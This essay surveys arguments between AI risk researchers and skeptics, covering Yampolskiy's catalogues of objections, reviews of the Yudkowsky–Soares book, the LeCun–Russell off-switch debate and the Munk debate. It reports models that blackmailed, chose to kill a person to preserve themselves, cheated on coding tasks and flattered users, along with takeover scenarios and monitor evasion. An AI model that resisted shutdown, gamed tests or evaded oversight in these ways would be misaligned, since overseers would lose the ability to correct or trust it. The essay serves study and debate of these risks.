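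He doesn't address the replies, however. AI companies propose to build systems that do profitable work, not a Doomsday Computer, and according to the Incentives premise, they will have strong reasons to go ahead. According to Alignment Difficulty, a dangerous system may also look attractive enough to deploy, so "don't build one" is useful advice only to people who can tell which systems are dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities in AI models have surprised their developers, who still understand little about how the models work inside.

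Pinker's advice not to build the machine would also have to be followed by everyone capable of building it. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. In September 2026, however, Amodei, Altman and Musk supported slower development, and Altman asked for government help with international coordination, which makes Pinker's advice look more practical than it did in 2023. But the president of the United States called the whole concern a hoax, and LeCun and Huang, who both expect AI to be safe, argued against alarm. People are less likely to refrain from building something if respected experts tell them it isn't dangerous.

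### Two catalogues of objections

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey lists about three dozen objections to worrying about AI risk. He sorts them into six groups: objections about priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics and bias, and a miscellaneous group. The list is useful because it shows how much ground popular skepticism covers. Yampolskiy doesn't match the objections to Carlsmith's premises, but it's easy to find at least one for each, if only roughly:

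| Carlsmith's premise | An objection from Yampolskiy's list |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Superintelligence is impossible |
| Incentives | Regulation will prevent problems |
| Alignment Difficulty | Safety is so easy that it will be solved automatically |
| Power-Seeking | Drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in |
| Disempowerment | We can always turn it off |
| Catastrophe | Let the smarter beings win |

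Some items on the list don't oppose the case for catastrophe. People who think AI can't be made safe, for instance, are included because they doubt the value of safety research, but they may be more worried about catastrophe than Carlsmith is.

Yampolskiy also sorts the skeptics themselves. Some are "ignorant of literature", meaning they seem unaware of the main books and arguments. Others are "skeptics of strawman", who have met only weak versions of the arguments. These categories correspond closely to levels 1 and 2, but he doesn't count the skeptics in each, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is. He does collect dozens of insults critics have used, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse".

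In his survey, Yampolskiy discounts the opinions of psychologists and web developers because they lack training in AI safety, but he lists the complaint that safety researchers can't code among the "biased objections". Jordan, on the skeptics' side, similarly says that many of the worried young people at AI companies aren't really engineers. Both are judging the speaker's qualifications instead of the argument.

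Yampolskiy also compares AI risk denial to climate change denial and appeals to a "scientific consensus". He limits the charge of outright denial to people who dismiss the dangers of existing systems, and admits that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker. This matters because the case for catastrophe is mostly about future systems, and there is no consensus on it like the one on climate change. He thinks the strongest argument is that somebody could design a dangerous AI on purpose. That is a serious worry, but it differs from Carlsmith's argument, which concerns goals that the makers did not intend.

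A deeper problem with the 2023 survey is that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a sound objection. Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", "Something is Impossible Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They distinguish skeptics, who accept some risk and want more research, from denialists, who dismiss it. They speak respectfully of the skeptics but promise to rebut the arguments of both groups.

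The survey's treatment of Rohin Shah shows the effect. Shah, a safety researcher, said in 2019 that AI had about a 90 percent chance of going well by default. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from those failures instead of just patching them. This is the technical optimists' best argument. The survey presents it under the heading about time illusions and replies that it isn't necessarily true and that preparing for the worst is prudent. But Shah never said it was necessarily true, and his estimate leaves about a 10 percent chance that things don't go well, which is roughly twice Carlsmith's original figure for catastrophe.

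## How critics answered one book: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

AI risk skeptics often answer different arguments, which makes their answers hard to compare. In the autumn of 2025, however, many critics read the same book. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) told general readers why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian listed it among the year's best books.

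Kraus's (2025) review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarizes the book's argument fairly. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, and nothing in physics prevents it. Engineers grow these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the results are good, so nobody can tell from those numbers what a finished system will do. Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, and what it wants will probably be strange. Similarly, evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence would see little use in keeping people alive and would win any fight with them. Engineers would have to get its goals right on the first try, and they are nowhere near knowing how.

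Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim than Carlsmith, who put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10 percent. They say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A critic can refute their claim by showing that the outcome is uncertain, but that wouldn't refute Carlsmith's.

### The essay from Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a long and hostile answer to the book, in November 2025. The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy. They say they want to engage with the people who think this will destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the AI safety community. They chose the book because it is the closest thing to a canonical case. They found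 it hard to answer because Yudkowsky and Soares explain themselves in parables and don't set out their premises cleanly. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

Risk researchers do lack an agreed text. But Carlsmith's report does set out its premises cleanly, and Barnett and colleagues never mention it.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object to how little evidence the book offers. In the chapter on why AI would have alien goals, Yudkowsky and Soares spend about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented company, and they cite practically no experiments. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about today's systems, so that people can check it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

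Yudkowsky and Soares do list six kinds of evidence for "alien drives" in an online appendix:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update.
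- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that this behavior is rare and distinctly human, and they point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor making humans more intelligent, and so should accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to humans.

This is a good reply to the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring, because wanting power is human too. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, since that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

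Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behavior of chatbots, because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, they argue, but there is no reason to believe so without specific evidence. The comparison would be closer if the employer had retrained the coworker after every unfriendly remark. People also have much more experience judging the motives of other people than judging why an AI system is polite.

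Two of the essay's charges don't fit together well. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the theory makes a prediction that turns out false, it is falsifiable. The charge of unfalsifiability works better as a complaint about conduct, like Popper's about people who won't accept a refutation. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and that the pair have always claimed afterwards that their theory allowed for the new evidence. That could be true, but the essay doesn't quote any of the old predictions, so readers can't check.

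### Evolution and the single try

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the network's numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Evolution also adjusts something step by step to meet an objective, but Barnett and colleagues say the similarity basically stops there. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, which they think is more like a child learning from the people around it. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

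A reader on the forum objected that developers adjust all those connections only through a simple score and a simple updating rule, which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every connection doesn't help much if nobody knows what to change it to. This objection weakens the claim that developers have fine control, but it doesn't make the analogy sound, because evolution and AI training differ in other ways. Kraus notes that no engineer watched over evolution, paused it to check progress, or introduced clever tests.

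The disagreement over whether people get only one try at making AI safe is more important, since technical optimists expect people to do it the way they made cars and planes safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI is able to kill everyone, but that the ideas have to work once it is.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where people can watch them fail and correct them. They also imagine people genetically engineering smarter humans over many generations. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but people would have had many chances to notice problems along the way.

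Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied to this in an appendix with a story about enslaved dragons. They say it doesn't matter much whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues respond that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That is a quibble, because the story is about captives who wait until they are strong enough to rebel.

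In their better response, the critics point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. This is evidence that gradual correction works. But all of it comes from systems too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the same methods will work on stronger ones. How reassuring the record is depends on whether dangerous systems will be much like their predecessors, which the record alone can't show.

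### Theology and money

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book has more in common with theology than with science. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares theorize about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, support their theories with long chains of abstract reasoning, explain them in allegories, and offer a stark choice between solving alignment and extinction. The critics wouldn't call every false belief theological. Belief in a flat Earth, for example, is wrong but starts from observations.

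Much of this fairly describes how the book reads. But the comparison doesn't show that any premise is false, just as astrology's superstitious origins don't show that it fails. Barnett and colleagues also rely on a long inference from cars and chatbots to machines that may be more intelligent than the people trying to fix them.

The essay reaches level 4 on the scale of engagement with the book, since it quotes the argument, disputes several steps and answers replies from the appendices. Its objections apply less to Carlsmith's argument. The case for gradual correction bears on his Alignment Difficulty premise, but his argument doesn't require AI motives to be alien or catastrophe to be certain.

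Many of the forum's readers were more interested in each side's financial motives. One found it hard to read Barnett and colleagues in good faith, because their business depends on accelerating AI. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that it would probably lose its donations if the two announced that the risk was low. Yudkowsky commented that a donor had separately given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice.

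Barnett conceded that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, which made the charge more plausible against him. But he had been publicly skeptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company, and he could have kept quiet. He thinks people's social groups influence them much more than money does. He also said that, as far as he could tell, only a very small number of people had engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still worked openly to accelerate AI. If he is right, most of the people accelerating AI haven't looked closely at those arguments.

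Barnett's record makes it unlikely that he adopted his views to help the company. It doesn't rule out self-deception, as another reader pointed out, but self-deception wouldn't make him wrong about evolution either. The person who suggested posting the essay on the forum complained that only one comment so far had addressed its substance.

### Which text a critic should answer

A more useful objection on the forum was that Barnett and colleagues had answered the wrong version of the argument. One reader was largely convinced of the danger but didn't find the book's case for it particularly strong. This reader would have accepted the essay as a book review, but Barnett and colleagues had set out to answer a whole community. Even if that community has no single text, they could have read several. The claim about alien preferences, for example, seemed unnecessary to this reader, because a superintelligence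 could be disastrous if it pursued anything that failed to capture what humanity as a whole wants.

Another participant defended the essay, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book carefully as the latest statement of their position, so a critic could reasonably take it as their best. Scholars compare different versions of an argument when they study Aristotle, but they don't usually do this for living writers outside academia. A critic who improves an argument before refuting it may also end up refuting something nobody believes. Yudkowsky and Soares would strongly reject a version of their argument without alien preferences. The participant agreed, however, that refuting them wouldn't refute AI safety researchers in general.

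Both readers have a point. A critic can fairly conclude that the argument in the most prominent text fails, but needs to read more widely before concluding that there is no good case for expecting catastrophe. Thorstad has done both kinds of work, addressing Carlsmith and Bostrom in his academic papers and beginning a series of blog posts in response to the book.

Informed reviewers disagree about which of Yudkowsky's writings presents his argument best. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier sends readers to his old blog posts, where "at least you'll be getting the real argument". Buck Shlegeris is a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and his coauthor, Nate Soares. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he says the arguments are cleaner in the book than in any other version he had seen.

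### Seven reviews on the scale

Four more reviews widen the range of sources. James Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025) appeared in the British magazine The Spectator, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* in the libertarian magazine Reason, and *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI. The economist Robin Hanson published *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on his blog.

The table lists these four with Collier, Kraus and Shlegeris. The reviews in it are a hand-picked sample of negative and mixed ones, so they can't show what share of critics reach a given level. Collier and Shlegeris aren't AI risk skeptics, since both worry about an AI takeover.

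| Review | Level | In the reviewer's words | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | "third-rate sci-fi" | Mocks the parables and leaves out the reasons the book gives for its main claims |
| Transformer | 3 | "a decent enough job of outlining these arguments" | States the argument fairly, then objects that humans keep monkeys around |
| Hanson | 3 | "seeing culture as minor relative to DNA" | Argues that the worry about strange values proves too much |
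| Shlegeris | 3 | "a big hole in their argument" | Separates the steps and rejects one, but sends readers elsewhere for the debate about it |
| Reason | 4 | "prediction without steering" | Rejects the book's definition of intelligence and answers the online defense of it |
| Collier | 4 | "selectively permeable to evidence" | Says the argument needs a sudden jump in AI ability and answers Yudkowsky's denial |
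| Kraus | 4 | "intelligence is not the same as power" | Disputes several premises and answers replies from the online supplement |

Ball says the book skips over why safeguards would fail and why a superintelligence would necessarily kill us, but it has chapters on both subjects. In one of them, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where reactions can escalate faster than people can respond, and to computer security, which has to withstand an intelligent enemy. Ball might have found this unconvincing, as Kraus did, but the Spectator review doesn't mention the chapter.

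Kraus doubts the book's argument because he thinks AI systems could help with the research needed to align their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls the second claim bold. He also thinks near-future systems might be capable enough to offer useful ideas and still safe enough to work with.

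Kraus also objects that the world in the book's story barely reacts to AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus expects job losses, scams and other visible disruptions to alarm people well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and thinks their alarm could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their online supplement that alarm may grow, but they say humanity doesn't respond well to shocks. Kraus answers that it would take a whole book to assess such a sweeping claim.

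Reason's review shows that a text can reach level 4 with a weak argument. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer replies that these are separate abilities, since Google Maps can predict your commute but can't drive your car. Yudkowsky and Soares had said online that good prediction sometimes requires steering, for instance to run an experiment. The reviewer answers that a weather model able to run experiments still couldn't control the weather.

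That is a fair answer, but the reviewer also claims that language models can't act in the world, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional software that people can understand. However, developers also train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. The reviewer never addresses the book's main reason for expecting AI systems to have goals, which is that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things.

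The reviewer makes a more interesting argument about complex systems. Markets also predict and steer, and they have made people richer without anyone fully understanding them. The reviewer adds that an AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that even a superintelligence couldn't predict accurately. This is relevant to the Disempowerment premise, but armies have conquered many countries without being able to predict their economies.

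Hanson and Transformer's reviewer test the argument against familiar cases. Hanson argues that if any change in values makes the future worthless, people should also dread their own descendants, whose culture will change even without AI. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider such changes minor. One of Transformer's readers answered the reviewer's example of monkeys by saying that humans destroy their habitats, and that their survival outside zoos is little evidence of our restraint. Another asked why anyone would want to be in the monkeys' position.

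### Collier's review and the reply to it

Collier argues that the book depends on fast takeoff, a sharp and rapid rise from AI less capable than people to AI that far surpasses them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. Without fast takeoff, she sees no reason to think that humanity gets only one try, because people could learn from each system how to handle the next. Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of her review, told her that his arguments didn't need fast takeoff. She disagreed, writing that without some radical break she found it very hard to believe that doom was certain.

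Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, answered on LessWrong with *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written about an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity, to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He also denied that gradual progress gives people more than one try. Suppose astronomers spot an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft will help, but the attempt still has to work. Similarly, people can learn a lot from weaker AI systems and still get only one chance with the first system able to take over.

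Harms was less careful on another point. Collier had written that current techniques do a reasonably good job of preventing the kind of open hostility shown by Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2023. Harms replied that nobody has solved alignment for current models, and offered to bet on it. Another reader pointed out that Collier hadn't said anyone had solved it.

Collier answered in the comments under Harms's post. She admitted that she had run several ideas together and that her most extreme wording wasn't accurate. She still thought the book's scenario needed a radical break between the dangerous system and earlier ones, with or without an intelligence explosion. In the story, engineers leave an AI called Sable thinking overnight, and it plans how to escape and take over. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The biologists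 she had talked to thought the kind of bioengineering in the story would require many slow experiments.

Mostly, though, she objected to the book's certainty. She said she would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

Another participant checked her description of Sable against the book and found errors. For example, Sable doesn't invent the nonhuman code it reasons in; its engineers built that in. Another reader thought the corrected version still supported her argument, since Sable does develop a new way of thinking that defeats the tools for monitoring it.

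Harms thanked her and agreed that the book doesn't prove that building a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, though he hadn't expected it to. He guessed that their main crux (a question whose answer would change their views of the larger dispute) was how a misaligned superintelligence might take over, but he didn't propose to pursue it. Both reached level 4, but they had an easier task than most opponents because they already agreed that the danger was real and differed mainly over how sure anyone should be.

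The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, had a similar exchange with one of its defenders. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the defender argued that it would be hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything necessary would go well, so racing to build superintelligence would carry at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he hadn't been arguing against one. In both exchanges, the book's defender ended up supporting a more modest claim, fairly close to Carlsmith's. That claim is easier to defend than the one in the book's title, and many of the book's critics already accept it.

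### What the book leaves unanswered

Critics also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring the best arguments against them. Collier lists objections they answer in the chapter on why AI would kill us, such as that humans might be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets. She thinks some of their answers are good. But people had made all of these objections by 2008, and she says the pair spend their time "shadowboxing against opponents they've been bored of for decades". Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers who expect to make AI safe sound like alchemists. This is level 1 treatment of the technical optimists, although other passages in the book do better.

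Shlegeris liked much of the book and recommends it to general readers, but he found most of the objections it answers "really naive and rudimentary". He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with today's techniques in today's world. But somebody may build it in a very different world, after researchers have spent years working with powerful AI and seeing it misbehave. To get from the narrower claim to the one in the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these changes wouldn't be enough to prevent everyone's death, and Shlegeris says they write almost nothing about this.

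The book's online resources go further, as Kraus's review makes clear, but they didn't satisfy everyone. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader who came away closer to worrying about extinction but unconvinced. They thought stronger arguments might well exist, but couldn't find them in the book or its online resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for people who knew little about AI, and a short popular book can't answer every specialist. They also had trouble finding some of their opponents' best arguments. Shlegeris thinks their case against using AI to do alignment research doesn't address the most thoughtful plans for it. He admits that hardly anyone had published those plans, and that several of the people who had developed them were discussing them only in person.

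## Debates and joint statements between the camps

Some skeptics and risk researchers have argued with each other in public. Someone writing alone can leave out an objection they can't answer, but an opponent in a debate will usually raise it. A debate can therefore show whether a person has an answer.

Debates can't show how well the average skeptic or risk researcher would do, because people who agree to debate tend to know the subject and feel sure of their position. A scientist who has never thought about AI risk will probably decline. A good speaker can also win with a bad argument.

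### LeCun and Russell in 2019

In 2019, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover by confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate, which intelligence doesn't produce "any more than horns do." LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, where it started a long argument with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the thread.

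One commenter told LeCun that informed people worry about AI seeking power and survival as steps toward other goals, and that LeCun never seemed to address this. Russell illustrated the same worry with a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot would necessarily press it, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

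Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a probability *p* of switching the robot off. The robot can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is one in a million.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot's interest in survival disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then.
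- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent engineers would include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved.
- Even a super-intelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is much less intelligent than you are, but it can still kill you.
- A second machine designed only to neutralize the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

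In his first answer, LeCun concedes that the robot has a reason to survive until the coffee arrives, even though nobody built in a drive to survive. In his other answers, he defends a different claim, that people would prevent or contain the problem. In Carlsmith's terms, he moved from denying Power-Seeking to denying Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. That's a legitimate move, and he is at level 4 because he was answering the standard reply to his own article.

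LeCun's safeguards work in the toy problem, up to a point. If the robot loses *c* points for harming the human, pressing the button earns it only 1 − *c*, so it will leave the human alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. But Zador, who was arguing that killing is rarely the best strategy, remarked that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. That robot would harm nobody, so it would still earn its full point. Russell replied that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

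In their exchange about the button, Zador and Russell addressed different questions. Zador asked who says that switching off the human is the best solution, since humans might retaliate. Russell answered that it is the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, and accused Zador of denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s could have been a 3. Russell's example shows that a machine can be dangerous without any urge to dominate, which is enough to answer the opinion piece. But it doesn't show how often real machines would face such a choice, which was what Zador questioned.

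LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building cars without brakes. Russell replied that developers already build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximizing clicks when the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into a system used by billions of people. The example supports both of them, since Facebook made the mistake and then changed course. But Facebook's software didn't resist changes to its objective, so the case is weak evidence about a machine that would.

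Bengio raised that possibility himself, suggesting that future AI might be clever enough to foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered this point directly, saying that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to spot fakes produced by another neural network. Bengio responded to the comparison, saying that such judges tend to be biased and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output.

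Russell engaged less well with LeCun's idea of machine guardians. He called it terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve, but he never explained what was wrong with it. Bengio guessed that Russell thought armed guardians could be misaligned too.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose bad objective nobody could change. Bengio had suggested another source of disagreement, that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not.

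LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it couldn't depart from what it had learned. That was a fair point in 2019, but it doesn't fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio debated again in Toronto on June 22, 2023, this time in front of an audience. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

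Audience support for the motion fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent afterwards, with the rest opposed, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the skeptics as the winners. Karl von Wendt reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently broke down at the end and the audience voted later by email. He doesn't know how many people replied, so the three-point shift could be noise.

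A notice from Munk Debates says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. But the totals show only the net change, which would also be 3 percent if 20 percent had moved one way and 17 percent the other. At the start, 92 percent had said they were open to changing their minds.

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the debaters for The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, before the debate. The table combines LeCun's and Mitchell's answers with von Wendt's summary of the debate.

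| Carlsmith's premise | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Accepts it, though important elements are still missing | Expects AI to remain below human level for a long time |
| Incentives | People won't want dangerous machines, so nobody has a reason to build them | Didn't dispute it |
| Alignment Difficulty | AI safety is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe | A superintelligence would understand what we really want |
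| Power-Seeking | People will build machines with no desire to dominate | AI has no desires at all |
| Disempowerment | Good people will have more powerful AI than bad people | The complexity of society protects it against sudden shocks |

The two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed about a lot. If LeCun is right that human-level AI is coming, Mitchell's main reason for not worrying no longer holds. Von Wendt suspects that their disagreement helped their side because it made LeCun look like the moderate between Mitchell and the risk researchers.

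Griffiths asked his guests which of their opponents' arguments they found most credible. LeCun chose the problem of designing AI to be safe, and said that chatbots like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". Anyone who thinks scaling them up will produce human-level intelligence should therefore expect that intelligence to be unsafe too. LeCun didn't think scaling would produce it, and bet that developers would abandon such models within five years, by mid-2028. In late 2026, AI companies were still building their leading systems on models that learn by predicting text.

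Mitchell said that the only plausible danger was people misusing AI, then explained why she didn't think even this could destroy humanity. Tegmark didn't name any argument from the other side. He said that many researchers had been dismissive and that he was encouraged to see this changing. On this one question, LeCun engaged with his opponents better than Tegmark did.

Mitchell had made her argument about understanding before. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she told Russell in 2021 that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what we mean and not care. One of von Wendt's readers thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to give this reply on stage. If so, the debate doesn't show whether Mitchell could have answered it.

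Von Wendt admits to being heavily biased toward the risk researchers, and his account reflects that bias. He writes that neither skeptic seemed very familiar with standard topics such as instrumental goals, though LeCun had argued mostly about instrumental goals in the 2019 thread. He also listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure concerned superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

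Steven Byrnes, another risk researcher, was more even-handed in *Munk AI debate* (2023). He complained that all four debaters kept drifting from whether the risk exists to what governments should do. They also argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, which the motion didn't mention. Byrnes thought Bengio came close to conceding that only people who expect superhuman AI within twenty years have reason to worry. He pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat.

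LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would deal with it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. Fire rarely spreads far, so a visitor might not consider it a big problem, but the fire chief thinks about it constantly. Byrnes believes his main disagreement with LeCun is technical, because LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to build obedient human-level AI and Byrnes expects that design to fail.

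The economist Joshua Gans attended as a skeptic and left as one, but he wasn't impressed by his own side. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he calls all four debaters too superficial to be convincing and says LeCun made him nervous about trusting scientists to fix the problems. Nobody gave his three main reasons for doubt:

- A superintelligence would have little to gain from a costly fight over one small planet.
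- It would have the same trouble controlling its improved successors as we would have controlling it, so it might improve itself slowly or not at all.
- If superintelligent machines often destroyed their makers and spread through space, we should have seen some by now.

The second is the most interesting, because it treats the difficulty of alignment as a reason to expect slower progress. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gans allows that the machine might control us in some other way, and Carlsmith would count permanent control as disempowerment even if everyone survived.

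### A joint text by two rival teams

The best-known statements of slow and fast AI progress both appeared in April 2025. "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes slow progress. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In July, people from both teams attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any.

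Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what the two teams agreed on. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the magazine Asterisk published the result in November. Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agreed on eleven points:

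1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. If people build and deploy strong AGI in the near future, it won't be normal at all.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
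7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Developers should be more transparent, and independent auditors should check their systems.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Most surprisingly, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the sixth point that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. This differs sharply from LeCun's view that people would have to be stupid to leave out the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor remain skeptics because they expect other kinds of control to limit the damage. The AI 2027 team thinks those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

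They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their estimates in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because developing it would require slow feedback from the real world.

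Some of the shared predictions are already out of date. The two teams thought AI might master the third version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test by 2027 or 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup. The teams also expected that AI still wouldn't discover new science independently in early 2029, though AI systems were already proving famous conjectures in mathematics in 2026.

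The teams easily agreed about the next few years because their theories predict much the same thing until AI can do most AI research. The AI Futures Project's earlier reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, called self-improvement the key disagreement and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as "something of a sideshow". In a guide to their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

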